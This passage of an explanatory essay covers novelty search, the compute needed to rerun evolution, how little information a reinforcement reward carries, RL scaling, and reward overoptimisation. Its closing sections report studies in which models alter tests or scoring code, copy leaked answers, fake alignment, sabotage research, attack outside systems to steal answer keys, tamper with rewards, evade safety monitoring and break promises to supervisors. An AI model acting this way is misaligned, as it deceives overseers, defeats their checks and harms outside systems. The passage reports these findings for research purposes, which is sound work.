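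The alternative, novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new. The novelty of a robot $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar results so far:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour among the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were novel when they appeared. The distance between two robots is the squared distance between their final positions. Once several robots have ended up in the same dead end, another robot that ends there gets a score near zero, so the search favours robots that end up elsewhere.

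The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal. As a control, the third method selected robots at random.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, against 56,334 for search using the goal-based score. On the hard maze, the goal-based score did no better than choosing at random.

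The last row shows the weakness of novelty search. With two walls removed, the robot could wander into the empty space outside, where there was always another new place to stop. The difference between 5 and 2 successes could be due to chance. Lehman and Stanley concluded that novelty search works best when the task limits what a candidate can do. The number of measurements seems to matter less, since recording the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once did not significantly worsen results in the enclosed maze.

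Later work mostly combined the two scores. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, used a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\cdot\text{fitness} + w\cdot\text{novelty}$$

*NOVELEAT* (Dinh and Wilikofsky, 2012) reports that this worked best with $w$ between 0.4 and 0.9. A student study, *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, found that a blend also beat either score alone in mazes without outer walls. MAP-Elites is a similar compromise because candidates compete on fitness only within their own category.

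Novelty search also depends on a well-chosen measurement. The designers defined a robot's behaviour as its final position, and the goal in a maze is to reach a particular position. When Lehman and Stanley instead defined behaviour as the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

### Biological evolution as an existence proof

Natural selection follows the same loop, and its score is the number of descendants an organism leaves. It produced human beings even though this score is a crude measure of intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection works against them in many environments.

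*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument, made by philosophers and technologists such as David Chalmers and Hans Moravec, that if the blind process of evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce something similar. In one version of the argument, engineers could, if all else failed, rerun evolution on a fast enough computer.

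Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at a time. If each has $10^5$ neurons, like a fruit fly, they have $10^{24}$ neurons in total, and adding other animals brings the total to about $10^{25}$. The simulation would have to run a billion times faster than real time. With a simple model that needs 1,000 calculations per neuron for each simulated second, the computer would have to perform $10^{25} \times 10^9 \times 10^3 = 10^{37}$ calculations per second.

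The estimated computing power needed ranges from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The least demanding neuron model mentioned requires about $10^{34}$, so the low end seems to assume an even simpler one. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed $10^{16}$. At the rate computers were then improving, reaching even the low end would have taken about a century.

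The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her 2020 report on biological anchors, which uses facts about brains to forecast how much computation powerful AI would need. Epoch AI summarizes her evolution anchor as the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. She multiplied about $10^{16}$ seconds by about $10^{25}$ calculations per second to get $10^{41}$ calculations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at around $2 \times 10^{25}$ calculations, so the evolution anchor is about five million billion times larger.

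In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt used the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun to bound the total. They calculated an upper bound of $2 \times 10^{40}$ if that energy were converted into computation as efficiently as in the human body, and $6 \times 10^{40}$ if as efficiently as in the brain. These bounds are close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods need an estimate of how much computation a brain performs.

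These figures are better read as upper bounds than as forecasts, because engineers can test for intelligence directly, skip mutations known to be lethal and avoid selecting for traits such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say such shortcuts could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. Language models have since reached research-level mathematics with a tiny fraction of $10^{41}$ calculations, but they began by imitating text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced.

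### Selection effects

Human existence shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but it may be very weak evidence of how often evolution does so. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, the intelligent inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them. If intelligence were that rare, a rerun of evolution would have to simulate a vast number of planets to produce it.

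Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on a disputed principle. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist, which makes easy evolution overwhelmingly more likely. Shulman and Bostrom note that drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observational evidence may seem objectionable, so they also look for evidence that doesn't rely on the assumption.

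Some evidence about how hard it is to evolve intelligence comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants all developed memory, complex learning and tool use on separate branches. Humans could have evolved even if those branches had not produced clever animals, so their success suggests that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals is not extremely hard. It is weaker evidence about the origin of neurons, or about the last step to human ability, which happened only once.

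The timing of human evolution also gives a clue to how many very improbable steps it required. If we heard only from people who had picked a series of locks within an hour, and many of the locks were very hard, they would typically have finished with little time to spare. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might have stayed habitable for roughly another billion, so humans arrived with some time left. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that if evolution had needed seven very improbable steps, only 21% of planets with intelligent life would have produced it this early. In the same model, it is unlikely that more than one such step has occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

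### The cost of the environment

The estimates above include brains but not the environment they lived in. Nature's fitness score came from that environment, where food, weather, predators and rivals determined which animals left descendants. Evolution already had this environment, as Shulman and Bostrom note, but a computer would have to simulate it.

The researcher Nuño Sempere raised this objection to Cotra's anchor, and the size of the correction depends on how much detail the simulated world needs. Spending $4 \times 10^{24}$ calculations per second on the environment would raise Cotra's total by less than half. That would give each 10-by-10-metre plot of the Earth's surface roughly the power of a good graphics card, enough for a detailed video game. If it were instead divided among $10^{21}$ worms and other tiny animals, each would get only about 4,000 calculations per second. At the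 other extreme, simulating the whole planet molecule by molecule would take about $10^{60}$ calculations. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to narrow this range but found it hard to make progress.

Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature and need far less computation. But someone would have to design it, and it would not automatically get harder as the candidates improved, as an opponent in self-play does. In nature, the environment got harder partly because other organisms were evolving too. Lehman and Stanley review attempts to reproduce such arms races in software. Some succeeded impressively, but many stalled at a mediocre level, cycled through the same strategies, or ended with one side so far ahead that neither could learn from the other.

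## How little a single reward tells the learner

Even with a perfect grader and an environment that is easy to run, a reinforcement learner usually gets one number per attempt, however long the attempt. That number carries very little information, and information theory can measure how little.

### Bits per attempt

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a model has probability $p$ of answering a problem correctly. If a teacher shows it the correct answer, as in imitation, it gains up to $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a checker reports only whether the model's own answer was right, the model gains on average at most

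$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The less likely the model was to find the answer, the more it learns from seeing it. When success is rare, though, it learns little from a verdict on the same problem, because the verdict is nearly always "wrong", which the model could have predicted.

| Chance of a correct answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a right-or-wrong verdict | Chance that 64 attempts include both successes and failures |
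|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 | 6% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 | 47% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 | over 99% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | over 99% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 | over 99% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 47% |

When a model succeeds 1% of the time, it takes about 80 right-or-wrong verdicts to match the information in one revealed answer. At 0.1%, it takes about 870. Above 50%, a verdict carries more information than a revealed answer, because the answer mostly confirms what the model would have written, while the verdict identifies its occasional failures. Verdicts are most informative at exactly 50%, the rate that self-play maintains automatically.

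A binary reward also doesn't show where the mistake is. *STRIDE* (2026) argues formally that such a reward carries at most one bit of information, and that a huge number of different chains of thought share the same score. An attempt with a slip in its last line and one that misread the question both get 0.

### The cost of each verdict

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write a whole attempt to get a fraction of a bit of information from the reward. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates the resulting loss of efficiency. In ordinary pretraining, the model is shown the correct next token at every step. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that knows how common each token is needs about 11, and for most of pretraining it needs about 3, because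 the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

For reinforcement learning, Ord based his estimate on DeepSeek-R1, whose first version used about 12,000 reasoning tokens per competition problem and whose next version used 23,000. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. He guessed that an agent uses about a million output tokens to attempt a task that takes a person an hour and a half, which would make the information per token about three million times less than in pretraining. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

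The exact factor depends on the text. OpenAI's recent loss of about 0.76 on its own code, discussed in the section on base models, is about 1.1 bits per token, so on such text the gap would be about a third as large. The gap widens again because reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text, uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI's estimates of training costs assume that chips deliver 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning.

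Ord stresses that both figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn far less. He also points out that much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a careless forum comment.

### Why a few bits can be worth a lot

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose about fivefold during a training run that provided very little reward information. Each of its 5.3 million attempts received one score for the answer and one for the format. If every score had carried a full bit, the rewards for the entire run would have totaled about 1.3 megabytes, less than many phone photos.

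Such gains are possible because the model itself produces the better answers, and the verdicts only have to identify them. The verdicts also measure success at the task, which is exactly what the developers want, whereas most of the bits in web text concern something else. And they apply to the model's own attempts. Web text may explain how to solve a type of equation, but it rarely shows how to recover from the particular mistakes this model tends to make.

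Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has worked, but suggests that the shortage of information limits how broadly it improves a model. He argues that a model can become very good at the tasks it practises but improve little elsewhere, whereas pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted. His example is DeepMind's early Atari agents, for which training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

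The evidence since then partly supports him. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved performance on mathematical tasks of varying difficulty but had a negligible effect on other subjects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model gained and the other lost. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming but did not produce broad gains.

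### Ord's estimate of the returns to compute

Ord's second claim is about how fast ability grows as developers use more computation for reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), he compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME problems as computation increases 100-fold. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% when the model used more computation on each answer (inference), and from about 33% to 66% when OpenAI used more for reinforcement learning.

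Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises accuracy half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. A later OpenAI chart fits this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute that spans o1 and its successor o3.

He then extended the estimate. Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times more inference improves a model about as much as 100 times more pretraining, roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. Matching that improvement by reinforcement learning alone would then take about a million times more compute. This last figure is the least reliable because it combines two rough conversions and extrapolates far beyond the data.

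The early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3, that tenfold increase raised the total cost by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, as a July 2025 chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10). Ord expected one or two more cheap increases, after which most progress would have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

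### Objections to the estimate

Ord writes that the poor returns fit with the shortage of information per attempt. But a constant shortage can't produce a shallower slope. Suppose accuracy follows $a + b\log_{10} C$, where $C$ is compute, and that reinforcement learning wastes all but one part in $k$ of it. Then

$$a + b\log_{10}(C/k) = (a - b\log_{10} k) + b\log_{10} C$$

The curve moves to the right, and its slope $b$ stays the same. It flattens only if training becomes less efficient as it goes on.

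Longer answers could have that effect. During R1-Zero's training, the average answer grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If skill depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone halves the slope of skill against the logarithm of compute. Developers can counteract this growth. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta describes training the model with a penalty on thinking time. On AIME problems, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve them with far fewer tokens, and later gave longer answers again as it improved further.

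Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord had little data. He read his slopes off a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers, although he found a version of the o1 chart with relative figures that confirmed the hundredfold range. Epoch AI also doubts that OpenAI tried hard to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was such a small part of the budget.

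Its other main objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. An OpenAI model from April 2025 used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. One from that December needed 5 million for about the same score, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. On this view, long answers are expensive mainly when an ability is new.

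Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference is often the cheaper option for a task the model can already solve. But it adds that reinforcement learning lets models solve some tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before, so for those tasks the two can't be traded off against each other.

### Published training curves

The efficiency of reinforcement learning also depends heavily on how developers carry it out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring this, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned mathematics. They fitted each training run with an S-shaped curve:

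$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate before training, $A$ is its ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the success rate is halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. Take invented values of 20% for $R_0$, 60% for $A$, 10,000 GPU-hours for $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 1 for $B$. The model then reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million.

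Some technical choices changed the ceiling. Calculating the network's final outputs with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling of one recipe from 52% to 61%. Epoch AI notes that the best recipe in the study had more than twice the slope of standard GRPO, though the study used much less compute than OpenAI did. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its results up to 100,000.

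Two companies reported steady gains from much larger training efforts in 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes improvement proportional to the logarithm of compute over thousands of training steps. Meta found the same pattern in Muse Spark's success rate on its training problems, both with one attempt and with 16. Accuracy also rose smoothly on problems the model had not trained on.

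A straight line on a logarithmic scale means diminishing returns, because each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The line may also be the middle of an S-curve. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two runs and could barely tell them apart. When they continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed close to the straight line, while the run that included programming levelled off. The 2026 curves therefore support Ord's view that returns diminish, but give no sign that progress is about to stop. They don't test his exchange rate, because they plot success against training, not inference.

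Part of Ord's forecast also rested on pretraining having stalled, but OpenAI's base models have been improving much faster since early 2026.

### Stronger base models

A stronger base model succeeds more often, so each reward gives the learner more information. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this benefit in chess. They pretrained small models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them with GRPO on puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

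Models with lower pretraining loss did better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed budget. A small budget should go almost entirely to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little on a weak model. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for one small model. Larger networks also make reinforcement learning more effective. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

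### Keeping the pass rate in a useful range

Developers can also use a curriculum, which is a rule for choosing training problems to suit the model as it improves. The information formula suggests favoring problems with middling pass rates, since a verdict carries at least 0.72 bits when the pass rate is between 20% and 80%, but only 0.08 bits when it is 1% or 99%.

Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. This raised the estimated ceiling, as did leaving out groups of attempts that all got the same score. But removing these problems is a drawback for developers who need very reliable models. As Ord points out, raising a success rate from 99% to 99.9% means training on tasks where nearly every attempt is scored as correct.

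Problems the model rarely solves are harder to deal with than those it nearly always solves, because someone has to find easier problems that lead up to them. Sampling more attempts at a hard problem makes a success more likely, but each attempt still provides the same tiny amount of information. Shorter tasks help because the model succeeds at them more often and uses fewer tokens for each reward.

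A value function can also save tokens by identifying attempts that are likely to fail before they finish. Suppose an attempt normally takes 30,000 tokens, and after 5,000 the value function estimates a 1% chance of success. Stopping there saves five-sixths of the tokens and loses little information. But this requires a value function that judges unfinished answers well, which DeepSeek was unable to train.

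### Partial credit

A grader can also return more than two possible scores. Five equally likely grades would carry up to 2.3 bits. A 32-bit number could in theory carry 32, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. (Grading each step of the reasoning is another form of partial credit, which a later section covers.)

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested partial credit on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The model answered questions that require linking several facts, and could search Wikipedia as often as it needed within a limit. They compared three rewards and trained three models with each:

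- Exact match gave 1 if the answer matched the reference word for word, after minor clean-up, and 0 otherwise.
- Word overlap gave partial credit for shared words. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.
- Word overlap with a floor also gave 0.1 to a wrong answer in the correct format.

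If the reference is "Johann Sebastian Bach", the answer "Sebastian Bach" scores 0 by exact match and 0.8 by word overlap.

The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question sets, using each model's best result within the first 180 training steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

| Reward used in training | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.1% |
| Word overlap | 30.5% |
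| Word overlap with a floor | 30.7% |

The exact-match reward did worst in all three comparisons, even though the test also measured exact matches. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that in too many groups every attempt scored zero, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. Their figures make this plausible. Early in training about 4.7% of attempts were exactly right, so at least 79% of groups of five would have contained no success. But they did not record the scores within each group, so this remains a hypothesis.

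When they finished, the models trained on exact match answered at least as well as the others. But on questions that needed several facts, they failed to finish 22.8% of their attempts, compared with 12.7% for word overlap and 5.0% with the floor. Exact match gives a finished wrong answer the same zero reward as an attempt that runs out of space, so it rewards finishing only when the answer is right.

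The result is suggestive but not firm. If the reward made no difference, exact match would still come last all three times by chance 1 time in 27. When Jayadas and colleagues let some of the runs continue, one exact-match model recovered and overtook a model trained with a different reward, so sparse rewards may just start slowly. They also cite a study of larger models in which plain word overlap did worse than exact match because the models rewarded for overlap stopped giving final answers.

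Partial credit can also reward wrong answers. If the reference is "Johann Sebastian Bach", answering with his son, "Carl Philipp Emanuel Bach", earns 0.29 for the shared surname. In the longest runs, the reward with a floor produced the highest training score of the three but the lowest share of exactly correct answers during training, because it gave credit for wrong answers in the right format.

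## What happens when a system is optimised against an imperfect score

In the last experiment, a reward that gave a little credit to wrong answers in the right format produced high training scores and few correct answers. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In reinforcement learning and search, the measure is the proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward. The true reward is how well an attempt does what the designers want.

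### How selection finds the errors

A proxy score is the true reward plus an error. Selecting the highest scores favours good attempts, but it also favours attempts whose errors happen to help them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. If the true reward $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, an attempt with proxy score $\hat{x}$ has an expected true reward of

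$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. That score is too high, but answers with higher scores are still better on average, so this kind of error makes optimisation less effective but not harmful.

Rare, large errors in the score are more dangerous. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score by exploiting a fault in the grader. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 10 answers will pick a worthless one about 0.1% of the time, but a system that picks from 10,000 will do so 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because training on these scores makes such answers more probable.

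### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this effect. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its scores as the true reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those comparisons, optimised language models against the smaller reward models, and tracked how the large model scored the results.

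They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. If $d$ is its square root, the true reward follows one curve for best-of-n, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and another for reinforcement learning:

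$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the errors reduce it. For best-of-n with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and falls back to its starting value of zero at $d = 10$. For reinforcement learning with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, it peaks at about 1.4 when $d = 2.7$ and returns to zero at $d = 7.4$.

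For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers and equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $b = 0.1$, the true reward starts to decline only after $d = 5$, which would take about 200 billion answers to reach, so nobody would see the decline. With a worse reward model ($b = 0.4$), the true reward peaks at about 12 answers, and at about 1,400 the selected answer is on average no better than one picked at random.

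Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, as the GRPO objective does, had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early.

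Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation in the two methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why neither method is always safer. Best-of-n can only pick answers that the model already produces, but it can concentrate on a narrow exploit among them. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, which can alter behaviour in many more ways, but it may need a lot of feedback to find a particular exploit.

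Later studies have mostly supported the rise and fall, but the exact formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so it was unclear which was correct.

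Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit on the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among answers and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and they give the policy no basis for choosing anything better than the best of those. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons provide no more information to guide optimisation, and optimising further risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

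The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely, even when random noise reversed a third of the comparisons. By this rule, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. However, the experiment used a model in place of human judges, and it selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

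A better proxy does not necessarily avoid the problem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy can fail this test even if it ranks every answer correctly, as in the following invented example.

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
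| Careful | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Superficial | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |

A policy that gives the careful answer 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time gets a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.8 each. If it switches to always giving the superficial answer, its proxy reward rises to 0.9 but its true reward falls to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the normal case. If a policy can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The result depends on allowing every such policy. In the example, the proxy is safe if the policy must always give the same answer, and they also show that useful unhackable proxies always exist for finite sets of policies. Language models assign probabilities to their answers, so the stricter result applies to them. But it proves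 only that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, under which hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the policy with a lower true reward than it started with. On the first curve above, true reward peaks at $d = 5$, but the policy counts as hacking only beyond $d = 10$.

### Cheating in large training runs

When a program checks the result, a policy that finds a flaw in the check often gets the full reward at once. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that altered the tests or scoring code, or found an existing answer that the grader used for checking. The tasks were in software development and AI research, and METR had tested them on people and AI agents to make them hard to cheat on. When asked, the models disavowed cheating, so they evidently knew that users did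 not want it.

The problem is also common during training. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early run, models copied leaked solutions in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of programming tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The models were therefore often learning from copied solutions.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The company gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments that the company had used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7 and knew to be vulnerable. As Mowshowitz recounts in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model began to misbehave more widely when it learned to cheat. It considered malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors, sabotaged research and pretended to be better aligned than it was.

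The documents may have contributed to this. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports an experiment that used only reinforcement learning, in which a model learned to cheat but did not show such severe misbehaviour.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which Anthropic trained a model of its Opus class on 80 production environments with known flaws. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

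However, the trained model behaved well in tests that had no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. So the misbehaviour spread widely among graded tasks but apparently not beyond them, whereas the 2025 study found more general misbehaviour. The two experiments differ in model, scale and method, and nobody has yet established which difference explains the contrasting results.

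### Whether models come to seek the score

A model can cheat out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without knowing that a grader exists. A reward-seeking model instead forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. It may never cheat if the grader happens to reward good work, so in ordinary training it looks exactly like a model that wants to do what its developers intend.

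To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about the grader by training two copies of it on different sets of invented articles and other documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and that users or developers preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour, and a large gap means the model follows the grader.

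They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
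|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its word nearly every time, which suggests that its honesty depended on what it thought would be rewarded.

The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests, though more strongly in some than in others. Preferences between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, changed much less. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat. That version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 trained in the same way changed far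 less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, attributes this to the model having learned to cheat less thoroughly.

The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

One explanation of how reward-seeking spreads comes from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form, the change is

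$$\Delta\bar{s} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $s$ is the level of the trait in an attempt and $w$ is the attempt's success, so a trait becomes more common if it tends to accompany success. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 30% of attempts, and those attempts succeed 50% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If training kept only the successes, 35% of the remaining attempts would contain such reasoning. After ten rounds with the same success rates, about 80% would.

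Optimising against a score can make a trait more common even if the score doesn't measure the trait and the trait doesn't cause success. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits that merely correlated with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced a more detailed framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

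*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, while a trick that exploits one environment helps only there. In a toy model, enough variety let reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also the obvious way to produce broad abilities. The hypothesis might help explain the result for Olmo 3 if that model's training was less varied than o3's, but nobody has tested this.

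A reward-seeking model could still be mostly harmless in ordinary use if it seeks reward only in tasks that look graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses a theory like this from the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist. In this theory, reflexes such as a clickbait writing style carry over from training to everyday conversations, but elaborate plans to obtain a reward do not, because they are useful only where a reward is available. The experiment by Qi and colleagues fits the theory. But they could also bring out the bad behaviour by adding a visible grader to an ordinary request, and an agent's normal work is full of tests and checks that resemble a grader.

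### What the remedies achieve

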